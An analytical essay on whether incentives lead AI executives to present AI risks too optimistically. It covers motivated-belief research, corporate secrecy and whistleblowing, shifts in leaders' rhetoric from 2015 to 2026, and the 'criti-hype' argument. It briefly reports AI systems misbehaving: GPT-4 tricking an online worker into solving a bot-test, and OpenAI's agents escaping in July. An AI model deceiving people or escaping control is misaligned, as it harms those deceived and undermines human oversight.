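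The extra confidence also made participants more persuasive. The researchers gave participants feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some people became more confident by luck. For each percentage point of added confidence, evaluators rated a participant's chance of being in the top two about 0.3 percentage points higher. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimate their performance when they expect to persuade others. In that study, participants who could look for information about their performance searched in ways that tended to turn up good news.

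Estimating your own test score is very different from estimating the effects of AI. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied a closer case at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned 473 debaters to argue for or against motions on subjects such as immigration and the regulation of big technology companies. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and, just before they spoke, answered questions for which they could earn money by being accurate. For instance, debaters on a motion about free movement in the European Union had to judge whether more than 35% of British people in a poll thought that Europe's border-free zone did more harm than good.

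Debaters who had to argue for the motion now rated facts that suited it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters who had to argue against it did. The two sides also differed by about 6 points on how likely the motion's supporters were to win in other rooms, where the debaters' own skill couldn't affect the result. After an hour of hearing the other side, the gap on facts shrank to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence grew to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 didn't clearly reduce either bias. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but just as overconfident about their side. The findings held up when Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the data in several ways.

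If a student can shift this much in 15 minutes, an executive who has pitched AI for ten years could plausibly have shifted further. AI companies hold some beliefs that are convenient if they want to build bigger models, though these beliefs may also be true. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as racing because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have also argued that more powerful models tend to be better at following users' intentions.

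The evidence for motivated belief is weaker than these experiments alone suggest. The shift among debaters was only about 21% as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, which Schwardmann and colleagues think may partly reflect journals' tendency to publish striking results. Some related findings have not replicated. Verrina (2025) repeated a well-known study in which people formed self-serving beliefs about others and found, if anything, the opposite pattern. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the failure of the largest attempt yet to repeat a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Neither replication tested whether preparing to persuade someone changes your beliefs, so I wouldn't dismiss the debating results because of them.

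Another problem with Trivers's explanation is that people are bad at spotting lies. In an experiment in *Why don't people lie more*, viewers believed true videos 56% of the time and false ones 52% of the time. If liars are believed almost as often as honest people, self-deception isn't much of an advantage. People might still persuade themselves for some other reason, such as having spent their time thinking up arguments for only one side. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this was part of the reason the debaters persuaded themselves.

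### What the company lets out

A company can sound optimistic even when its staff hold a range of views, if only the optimists speak publicly. For example, its researchers might finish ten careful studies, five reassuring and five worrying. If managers approve all the reassuring ones but only one of the others, the public sees six accurate studies, five of them reassuring.

OpenAI used to discourage criticism through its exit paperwork. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019 and became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign and then talked to Piper. Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if it was never enforced, the threat could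 still deter criticism. The company later dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

The *Right to Warn* letter followed in June 2024. Its signatories wanted companies to promise not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against people who speak up when other channels fail. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and that no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them.

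Companies can also control what their researchers publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, wanting more freedom to write. His team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI disbanded it and moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) noted an earlier conflict over research at OpenAI, in which Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

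The most relevant dispute concerns economic research, which can bring possible bad news about jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's negative economic effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's economic research team, had left that September. His farewell message said the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member had left. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution and, because it was putting AI into the world, also had to build solutions to the problems.

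That is a reasonable view of a company's purpose. It is also compatible with Cunningham's complaint, because a team that must offer a solution with each problem will publish research on fewer problems.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a study finding that 18% of US jobs were at "relatively higher risk" from AI in the near term, and that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to disappear. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* described the study as pushing back against gloomier forecasts. But 18% of US jobs is nearly 30 million, and OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". OpenAI would publish a study like this whether it was burying bad news or its economists had honestly reached a mild conclusion, and outsiders can't tell which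 without seeing any studies it didn't publish.

In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London over legally binding limits on what employees can say. The employees want to be free to discuss AI's risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Every technology company needs some secrecy to protect its designs, but an agreement broad enough to cover trade secrets can easily cover embarrassing safety problems too.

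### The staff who spoke in September 2026

The best evidence against all this is how much AI company employees have said in public. Coxon had worked on training AI models for three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 Coxon resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post got more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's similar complaint in 2024 got 6.1 million (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

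Several people who still worked at Anthropic then agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

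In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Nolan puts the number at over 1,300. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who in November described a dangerous and widening gap between AI's power and human control.

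Coxon's finances make it hard to dismiss the resignation as an attempt to raise the value of Anthropic's stock. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any equity vests, and Coxon left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, but accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too.

These statements allow a rough comparison between insiders and people who have less to gain. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is at least as pessimistic, even though it covers only the next ten years and the survey set no such limit. One person's estimate can't represent a company of thousands, but it isn't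 what we'd expect if a stake in Anthropic reliably made people optimistic.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees tend to own the most equity, so if money made people hopeful about risk, they should be the least concerned. Selection might explain why they aren't, since many of Anthropic's earliest recruits joined because they were worried. If so, selection makes the picture less rosy, and its effect is apparently stronger than that of money.

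Departures from AI companies also suggest that some employees hold back criticism while they have a job to protect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 specifically to speak freely about risk, and Leike and Kokotajlo made some of their best-known criticisms as they left their jobs or afterwards. These cases aren't a fair sample, because people who leave happily rarely post about it.

The September posts were mostly opinions about where AI is heading, and Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. A company could allow its staff to say that AI might kill everyone while withholding its safety test results. Anthropic's reputation rests on taking these dangers seriously, so posting worries about AI is probably less risky for an employee there than at a company that markets itself on convenience. A month later, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House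 wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, but people who do that work hear from employees who never post anything.

The idea that incentives lead developers to present AI too optimistically looks weak for warnings about AI in general, and considerably stronger for what companies disclose about their own research and safeguards. An employee can share a fear publicly in one post, but usually needs permission to publish an internal study.

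### Why the remedies differ

A rule against lying would catch an executive who says something they don't believe, if someone finds evidence of it, such as an email. It would not stop a founder from sincerely giving a forecast that is too optimistic, such as 1.5 when the true value is 0.

To correct for selection, the public needs to hear from people who know the technology well and decided not to join a company, or who joined one and left. Listeners could also discount what founders say. In the worked example, someone who knew that only people with forecasts above 1 started companies could work backwards from the founders' average of 1.5 to the true value of 0. In practice, nobody knows that threshold, so it's easier to ask the people who stayed out.

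Motivated belief is harder to correct. Paying debaters ten times as much for accuracy didn't clearly help, and neither did making them listen to the other side for an hour, so fines and panel discussions may not fix the problem. Asking people who don't have a side may help more. At the online competitions, the adjudicators answered the same factual questions as the debaters without having to argue for anything. On a scale where higher numbers favour the motion, their average answer was 54.6, between the two teams' averages of 51.5 and 60.5. A company could let people who don't sell a model, and don't report to anyone who does, decide whether it is safe.

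Outside experts, however independent, can't correct a company's filtered account of its safety tests if they have never seen the tests. They would need auditors with a right to see internal results, or employees who can publish them without losing their jobs. But protecting whistleblowers doesn't help at a company where everyone sincerely believes the product is fine, because nobody there sees a problem to report.

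## What AI leaders have said, from 2015 to late 2026

The third premise is that the public record is rosier than the evidence, or than the speakers' own beliefs. AI leaders have both promised to cure cancer and predicted extinction. Nobody has measured the whole record, but two academic studies and a campaign group's report card have each covered part of it. They mostly measure tone and emphasis, so they can't be used to judge whether a hopeful statement was true.

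### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

In September 2024 Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words on AI and prosperity. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, roughly ten times as long, followed in October. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) found the same four rhetorical moves in both essays.

Barkett calls it self-exemption when a writer criticises grand prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but then predicts the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett argues that this differs from the hedge careful writers often put before a bold claim, because a real hedge makes the later claims smaller and Amodei's doesn't.

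Teleological naturalization means presenting AI as the next step in history instead of something particular companies decided to build. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and then the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that democracy and the rule of law are "where humanity was already headed" and that AI could get us there sooner.

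Both men also mention risks and then explain why their hopeful forecasts still hold, a pattern Barkett calls qualified acknowledgment. Altman mentions job losses, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that could slow progress, such as a shortage of data and the time physical experiments take, but still expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within five to ten years.

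Implicit indispensability means making a company seem necessary without openly promoting the company. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. But both essays describe a future that requires very powerful AI, which few companies besides the writers' own could build.

Because rival companies have good reason to sound different from each other, Barkett thinks the pattern they share comes at least partly from the position both occupy, and not just from their leaders' personalities. This would support the incentive argument, but the study doesn't compare the leaders with anyone outside that position. A retired professor with no shares in an AI company might also open a hopeful essay about AI modestly, appeal to history and answer a few objections, so the first three moves may just be how people write hopeful essays.

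The two essays may also be unusual for their authors. Amodei begins by explaining why he and Anthropic had mostly avoided talking about AI's benefits until then. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures could explain some of the similarity, and doesn't claim that either man is wrong about the future.

### Fourteen texts, scored

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) used a larger sample and quantified its findings. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina started with a list of 19 leaders of technology companies and venture capital firms, picked the seven who had written most on the subject, and analysed two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

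The method involves labelling individual sentences. A sentence that treats technology as the engine of progress earns points for the doctrine, and a sentence that admits a risk earns points against it. Each label is worth one or two points, and the totals are adjusted to give points per 1,000 words. Two scores follow:

adherence = points for − points against

balance = the smaller of the two ÷ their sum

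A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

The typical text was moderately favourable to the doctrine, but the authors varied a lot. Marc Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledges no concerns. *The Intelligence Age* also had one of the highest adherence scores. The remarks on safety policy that Amodei prepared for a British government summit in November 2023 were at the other extreme. In the 13 texts that acknowledged a risk, the author then justified it, played it down or proposed something like a technical fix.

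Five of the seven authors showed more adherence in their second text than in their first, and four of those five also became less balanced. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was slightly critical in 2020 and strongly favourable in 2025. The investor Vinod Khosla went from neutral in 2017 to strongly favourable in 2024. Pérez-Urbina describes a general rise in enthusiasm and a wider spread of views after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The suggested causes are impressive technical progress, a rush for commercial gain, competition with China and a reaction against the talk of safety that had dominated early 2023.

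The evidence for that finding is weaker than it seems, because only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after. Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Mustafa Suleyman wrote both of their texts after ChatGPT's release, and the investor Hemant Taneja wrote both of his before it. The occasions also differed. Pichai's 2020 article was called *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, while his 2025 article accompanied a Paris summit that was mainly about opportunity. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences between texts may reflect the audience and not a change of mind.

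A high adherence score doesn't necessarily mean that a text is rosy. Admitting a risk counts one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical solution counts two points for it. So an engineer who wrote, "Our model could help someone make a weapon. We're building a filter to stop it," would score slightly in favour of the doctrine, even if the statement was frightening and accurate. Pérez-Urbina, the paper's only author, openly opposes the doctrine, and someone else might have labelled the sentences differently.

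The two studies disagree about *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett thinks it has the same underlying structure as Altman's essay. Pérez-Urbina classes it as "benign techno-optimism", meaning that Amodei has great hopes but denies that progress is automatic and makes proposals that don't rely on technology. They disagree because Pérez-Urbina takes the caveats into account, whereas Barkett asks whether they make the predictions any smaller. Neither study checks the essay's predictions against the evidence, which would be necessary to find out whether it is rosy.

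### Grading companies on candour

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. It also publishes a regular report card on AI companies, which includes an indicator of how openly a company and its leaders discuss the possibility of catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2025, reported that Anthropic's leaders discussed extreme risks regularly, OpenAI's sometimes and Meta's rarely. Google DeepMind's leaders often raised the subject in interviews, but those of its parent company, Google, did not. The index also reported that Altman's tone had become "notably more optimistic".

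A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found much the same pattern, except that Anthropic's warnings had become sharper and Meta was paying more attention to catastrophic risks. The institute's expert panel also graded companies on sharing information, giving Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and Elon Musk's company xAI a D. These grades combine ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, so they don't measure candour alone.

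The institute also concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political group that has raised over $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups.

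Anthropic wasn't on that list, but in February 2026 it replaced some binding safety commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

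There are good reasons to be cautious about the index. The Future of Life Institute admitted in 2025 that its research on this indicator had no formal structure and was probably skewed towards what the media had covered. The indicator is based on how often, how specifically and how prominently leaders talk about catastrophe, so a leader who exaggerated a danger could score better than one who honestly thought it was small.

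The index also gives companies credit for endorsing the institute's own statement against building superintelligence. The panel includes respected academics, but some are also campaigners. One panel member, David Krueger, initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and told the Future of Life Institute that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". Someone who thinks the risk is low would grade the same record differently.

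### Fear, then licensing: 2015 to 2023

Another approach is to compare how leaders' statements changed over time with what was happening around them. Their tone should change when they need something new from investors or politicians if incentives drive it, or after they learn something new if evidence does, though leaders often have new needs and new evidence at the same time.

In 2015, the same year as his remark about the end of the world, Altman published a blog post on "why machine intelligence is something we should be afraid of". He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit at the end of that year. Warning about AI may have helped him recruit worried researchers, but he didn't yet have an AI business to protect.

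Eight years later, ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Altman still sounded afraid. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", wrote that OpenAI would treat the risks as if they were existential, and urged the US Senate to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. This counts against a simple incentive account, under which Altman should have sounded more optimistic once his company suddenly became valuable.

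However, OpenAI also lobbied European officials that year to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company argued that models such as GPT-4 shouldn't face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. This lobbying is easier to explain by incentives than the speeches are.

Musk's tone on AI risk barely changed when his interests did. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, founded xAI in 2023, and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. In 2026 he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". That warning may have helped his case, but owning an AI company didn't stop him from talking about the danger. His warnings also didn't lead to much visible caution at xAI, where the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

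### The hopeful turn: 2024 and 2025

Altman's tone changed most over the next two years. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), written after *The Intelligence Age*, he said that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". In May 2025, two years after asking for licensing, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

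This reversal is the clearest evidence for the incentive account. AI had become more capable, and nothing had shown that licensing was no longer needed, but the politics had changed. Pérez-Urbina recounts that Donald Trump's administration had replaced Joe Biden's safety-focused executive order with one about removing barriers, and had publicly backed a $500 billion investment project led by OpenAI. This gave OpenAI an obvious reason to stop asking for regulation.

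Altman could reply that the evidence had changed too. Hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots without a catastrophe, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, so slow approvals might have given China the lead. Both points are reasonable, but they support lighter licensing at least as well as no licensing.

The same political change affected people differently. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Pichai said there that the biggest risk could be missing out. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it lacked urgency.

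Demis Hassabis works for Pichai's company but calls deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". The difference in tone may come from their jobs, since Hassabis runs a research laboratory and Pichai runs a large public company, or the two may simply disagree.

OpenAI's tone didn't move in one direction either. In November 2025 the company described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and asked whether the whole field should slow down at some point. Trump was still president, so a change of government can't explain this. OpenAI linked the question to systems that might soon improve themselves, which fits the evidence account better.

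### The reversal on jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Investors could read the warning as a revenue forecast, so it fits both accounts.

He repeated it in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers. He wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether our institutions were mature enough to use it. Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast as*, found the language slightly starker and some of the timelines shorter than in Amodei's earlier warnings. Investors still backed Anthropic heavily that spring, so he had little financial reason either to write the essay or to hold it back.

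The mood changed in April, when a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction. An NBC News poll had recently found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, then said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*).

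Lehane criticised both "doomers" and people who promise everyone a life of leisure by the beach. Incentives aren't needed to explain this, since anyone might ask for calmer language after an attack on a colleague. But he also said that AI companies should do a much better job of explaining why AI would be "really good" for people and their families. He was asking for more claims about AI's benefits, which is what the incentive account predicts from a company that has poor polling and is preparing to sell shares.

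The job forecasts softened in May and June. Altman conceded that OpenAI's leaders had misjudged white-collar work, and Amodei said that falling AI costs could create new demand for workers. Axios pointed out that the change came as both companies were expected to go public and consumers were growing more hostile to AI.

Some evidence also supported the softer view. Angelo cites a February study of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and the US unemployment rate was only 4.3% in March. But similar evidence was available when Amodei was still repeating his warning. Business leaders at Davos had told Kahn in January that they doubted the warning. One year of little effect is also weak evidence against a forecast that runs for up to five years.

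Between January and June, polls, the attack and the coming share sales changed the leaders' situation more than labour statistics did. I'd therefore attribute this reversal to both incentives and new evidence, but probably more to incentives. Even so, the new forecasts could be more accurate than the old ones. Altman's also admits an error, which people don't usually do without a reason. If the earlier warnings were exaggerated, worries about public opinion may have pushed these leaders closer to the truth.

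### Calls for restraint in June and November 2026

As these companies became more cheerful about jobs, they also grew more worried about controlling AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes what they published in early June. Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries because it thought AI systems were close to improving themselves with little human oversight. Amodei wrote that transparency rules were no longer enough and asked for binding regulation. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow the development of frontier AI.

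In the same two weeks, both companies filed confidentially to go public and Anthropic released its most capable public model yet. The Next Web suggested a charitable explanation for the warnings, that the companies wanted rules that would also apply to their competitors, and a less charitable one, that the warnings required no sacrifice and might protect the companies' reputations later.

Executives' forecasts about jobs softened, but their warnings about control became louder. Optimism before a share sale would explain the softer forecasts, but not the louder warnings. New evidence explains the warnings better. Anthropic disclosed that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software, which is a good reason to think harder about AI that builds AI.

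But the companies gave up very little by issuing the warnings. The Future of Life Institute noted that the pauses the companies endorsed would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first, so investors could still expect Anthropic to launch its next model on time.

Support for a specific law is stronger evidence of sincerity because the law might pass. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety in 2026, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. This was a change for OpenAI, which had fought a California safety bill in 2024, arguing that the bill would hinder innovation. OpenAI also said that states needed a "common baseline", which would suit a company that dislikes following different rules in each state.

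On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

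Earlier in the year, at a summit in India, Altman had argued that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms". By November he wanted safeguards in place before developers built it. He may have sincerely changed his mind after events such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and the company's mathematical breakthrough in September.

OpenAI also had reasons to look responsible, because it faced several lawsuits and had a share sale ahead. A limit agreed by everyone would also hold back its rivals. But few investors would be pleased to hear that a company might never build its most valuable product. The proposal fits both accounts, but it fits the evidence account somewhat better.

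### Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon

Until 2025, Meta's leaders were more dismissive of catastrophic risk than those of any other large American developer. Its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." and said that researchers should first find a hint of how to design something smarter than a house cat. Mark Zuckerberg described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". These views were convenient for Meta, which was lobbying the European Union for lighter rules on general-purpose models and exemptions for open-source ones. But LeCun's view was also a technical judgement that a scientist with no Meta shares could have held.

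LeCun left Meta in November 2025, and Alexandr Wang now leads its AI work. Before he joined, Wang co-wrote a paper calling superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and warning that rogue actors could use it to engineer bioweapons. After joining, he spoke of the risk of losing customers, saying that people wouldn't "hire us for the job if we're not doing it responsibly".

Two quotations from such different settings can't prove much, though. The Future of Life Institute also found that Meta's official safety documents now discuss catastrophic risks in more detail than before, so Wang's arrival may have changed the company as well.

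Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is the company's best-known voice on AI. His article *Containment for AI*, published in January 2024, two months before he joined Microsoft, received one of the most critical scores in Pérez-Urbina's sample. By early 2026 he was predicting that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. That prediction is compatible with believing that AI needs firm control, but it is much more useful for selling office software.

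Leaders at Nvidia and Amazon have written much less in this debate. Five of them were on Pérez-Urbina's original list of 19, but none had enough long-form writing to make the final seven. Both companies sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they can profit whichever developer succeeds. They have less need to persuade the public that they should build superintelligence themselves.

This fits Barkett's idea that long essays about humanity's future come from companies in a particular position. But executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang may do most of their persuading in speeches and interviews, which Pérez-Urbina mostly left out.

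Companies can also seek political help without publishing essays. Kahn wrote that leaders at Microsoft, Google, Meta and especially OpenAI and Nvidia had gone out of their way to get close to the Trump administration. He assumed they wanted help building data centres and power plants, and allies against regulation. Nvidia's leaders, unlike OpenAI's, haven't written at length about catastrophe, yet both apparently wanted the same things from Washington.

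## Whether warnings of danger are also sales talk

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, so the heads of three leading AI developers publicly agreed that their industry might cause human extinction.

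The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. Of the first 50 signatories listed, 21 worked at technology companies and most of the others worked at universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign.

The biggest problem for the argument that incentives make AI leaders too optimistic is that they also warn of extinction, which a company that wanted people to feel good about AI would be unlikely to mention. Many critics reply that the warnings are promotion too. They argue that calling AI dangerous implies it is powerful, which attracts investors, that the danger justifies rules only the largest companies can afford to follow, and that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Any of these claims could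 be true without the others.

### Danger as a sign of power

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to excite investors, since something that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Warnings also bring free publicity and let a company present itself as the safe alternative. Ng doesn't think this requires a plan. He has watched people make a mild remark about danger, enjoy the attention, say something stronger and then feel obliged to stay consistent. He also cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies.

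Richard Seymour made the same case more bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe AI alarm as an odd kind of moral panic, the sociologists' term for public outrage out of proportion to the harm. Politicians and newspapers usually stir up such a panic about a disliked group. With AI, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, the alarm comes from people who run the companies and want enormous sums of money to build what they are warning about.

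Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, is known for the term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but treats them as reasons for fear instead of hope. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* took up the idea. On this view, a critic can be sincere, and even hostile to a company, and still advertise its product.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example. In a much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked an online worker into solving a test that keeps out bots. OpenAI told the story in its published report on the model but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped GPT-4. The omission made GPT-4 seem both scarier and more impressive than it was.

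People do take warnings of danger as a sign that AI is powerful, and companies can exploit this. There is much less evidence that talk of extinction brings in money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that there was no evidence it had increased investment. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the talk. Their paper is philosophical rather than statistical, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

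Still, their alternative explanation is a good one, and a similar one fits more recent events. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. That growth was attractive to investors without any warnings of catastrophe.

The sales theory better explains warnings about narrower dangers. Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A bank that hears this has a direct reason to buy access, because attackers may soon have something similar. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for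 $100 million. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, and he was not a neutral critic, since his company competes with Anthropic.

Predictions of job losses can also sell software, since an employer who hears that AI will replace half a department may think of the savings on wages. Warnings of extinction are a much weaker sales pitch because they give customers no reason to buy. In April, Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, and observed that executives had moved on from warning about extinction to warning about jobs.

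### Rules that only large companies can afford

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means getting rules or regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's.

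Warnings of danger could benefit a large AI developer if they led to a safety law with fixed costs. If the law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might willingly pay that to drive the small one out of the market.

Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, and Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with little revenue or low spending on training. In the example, exempting companies with revenue under $500 million would eliminate the small company's cost, so the law would slightly help it against the large one. A developer just above the threshold would have a stronger objection, since it would pay 4% of its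 revenue.

Sacks also objected that a federal testing agency, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences, would delay models in long queues. That may be a good reason to oppose the agency, but Anthropic's models would be delayed too, so the prospect of delays is weak evidence that Anthropic is plotting against its rivals.

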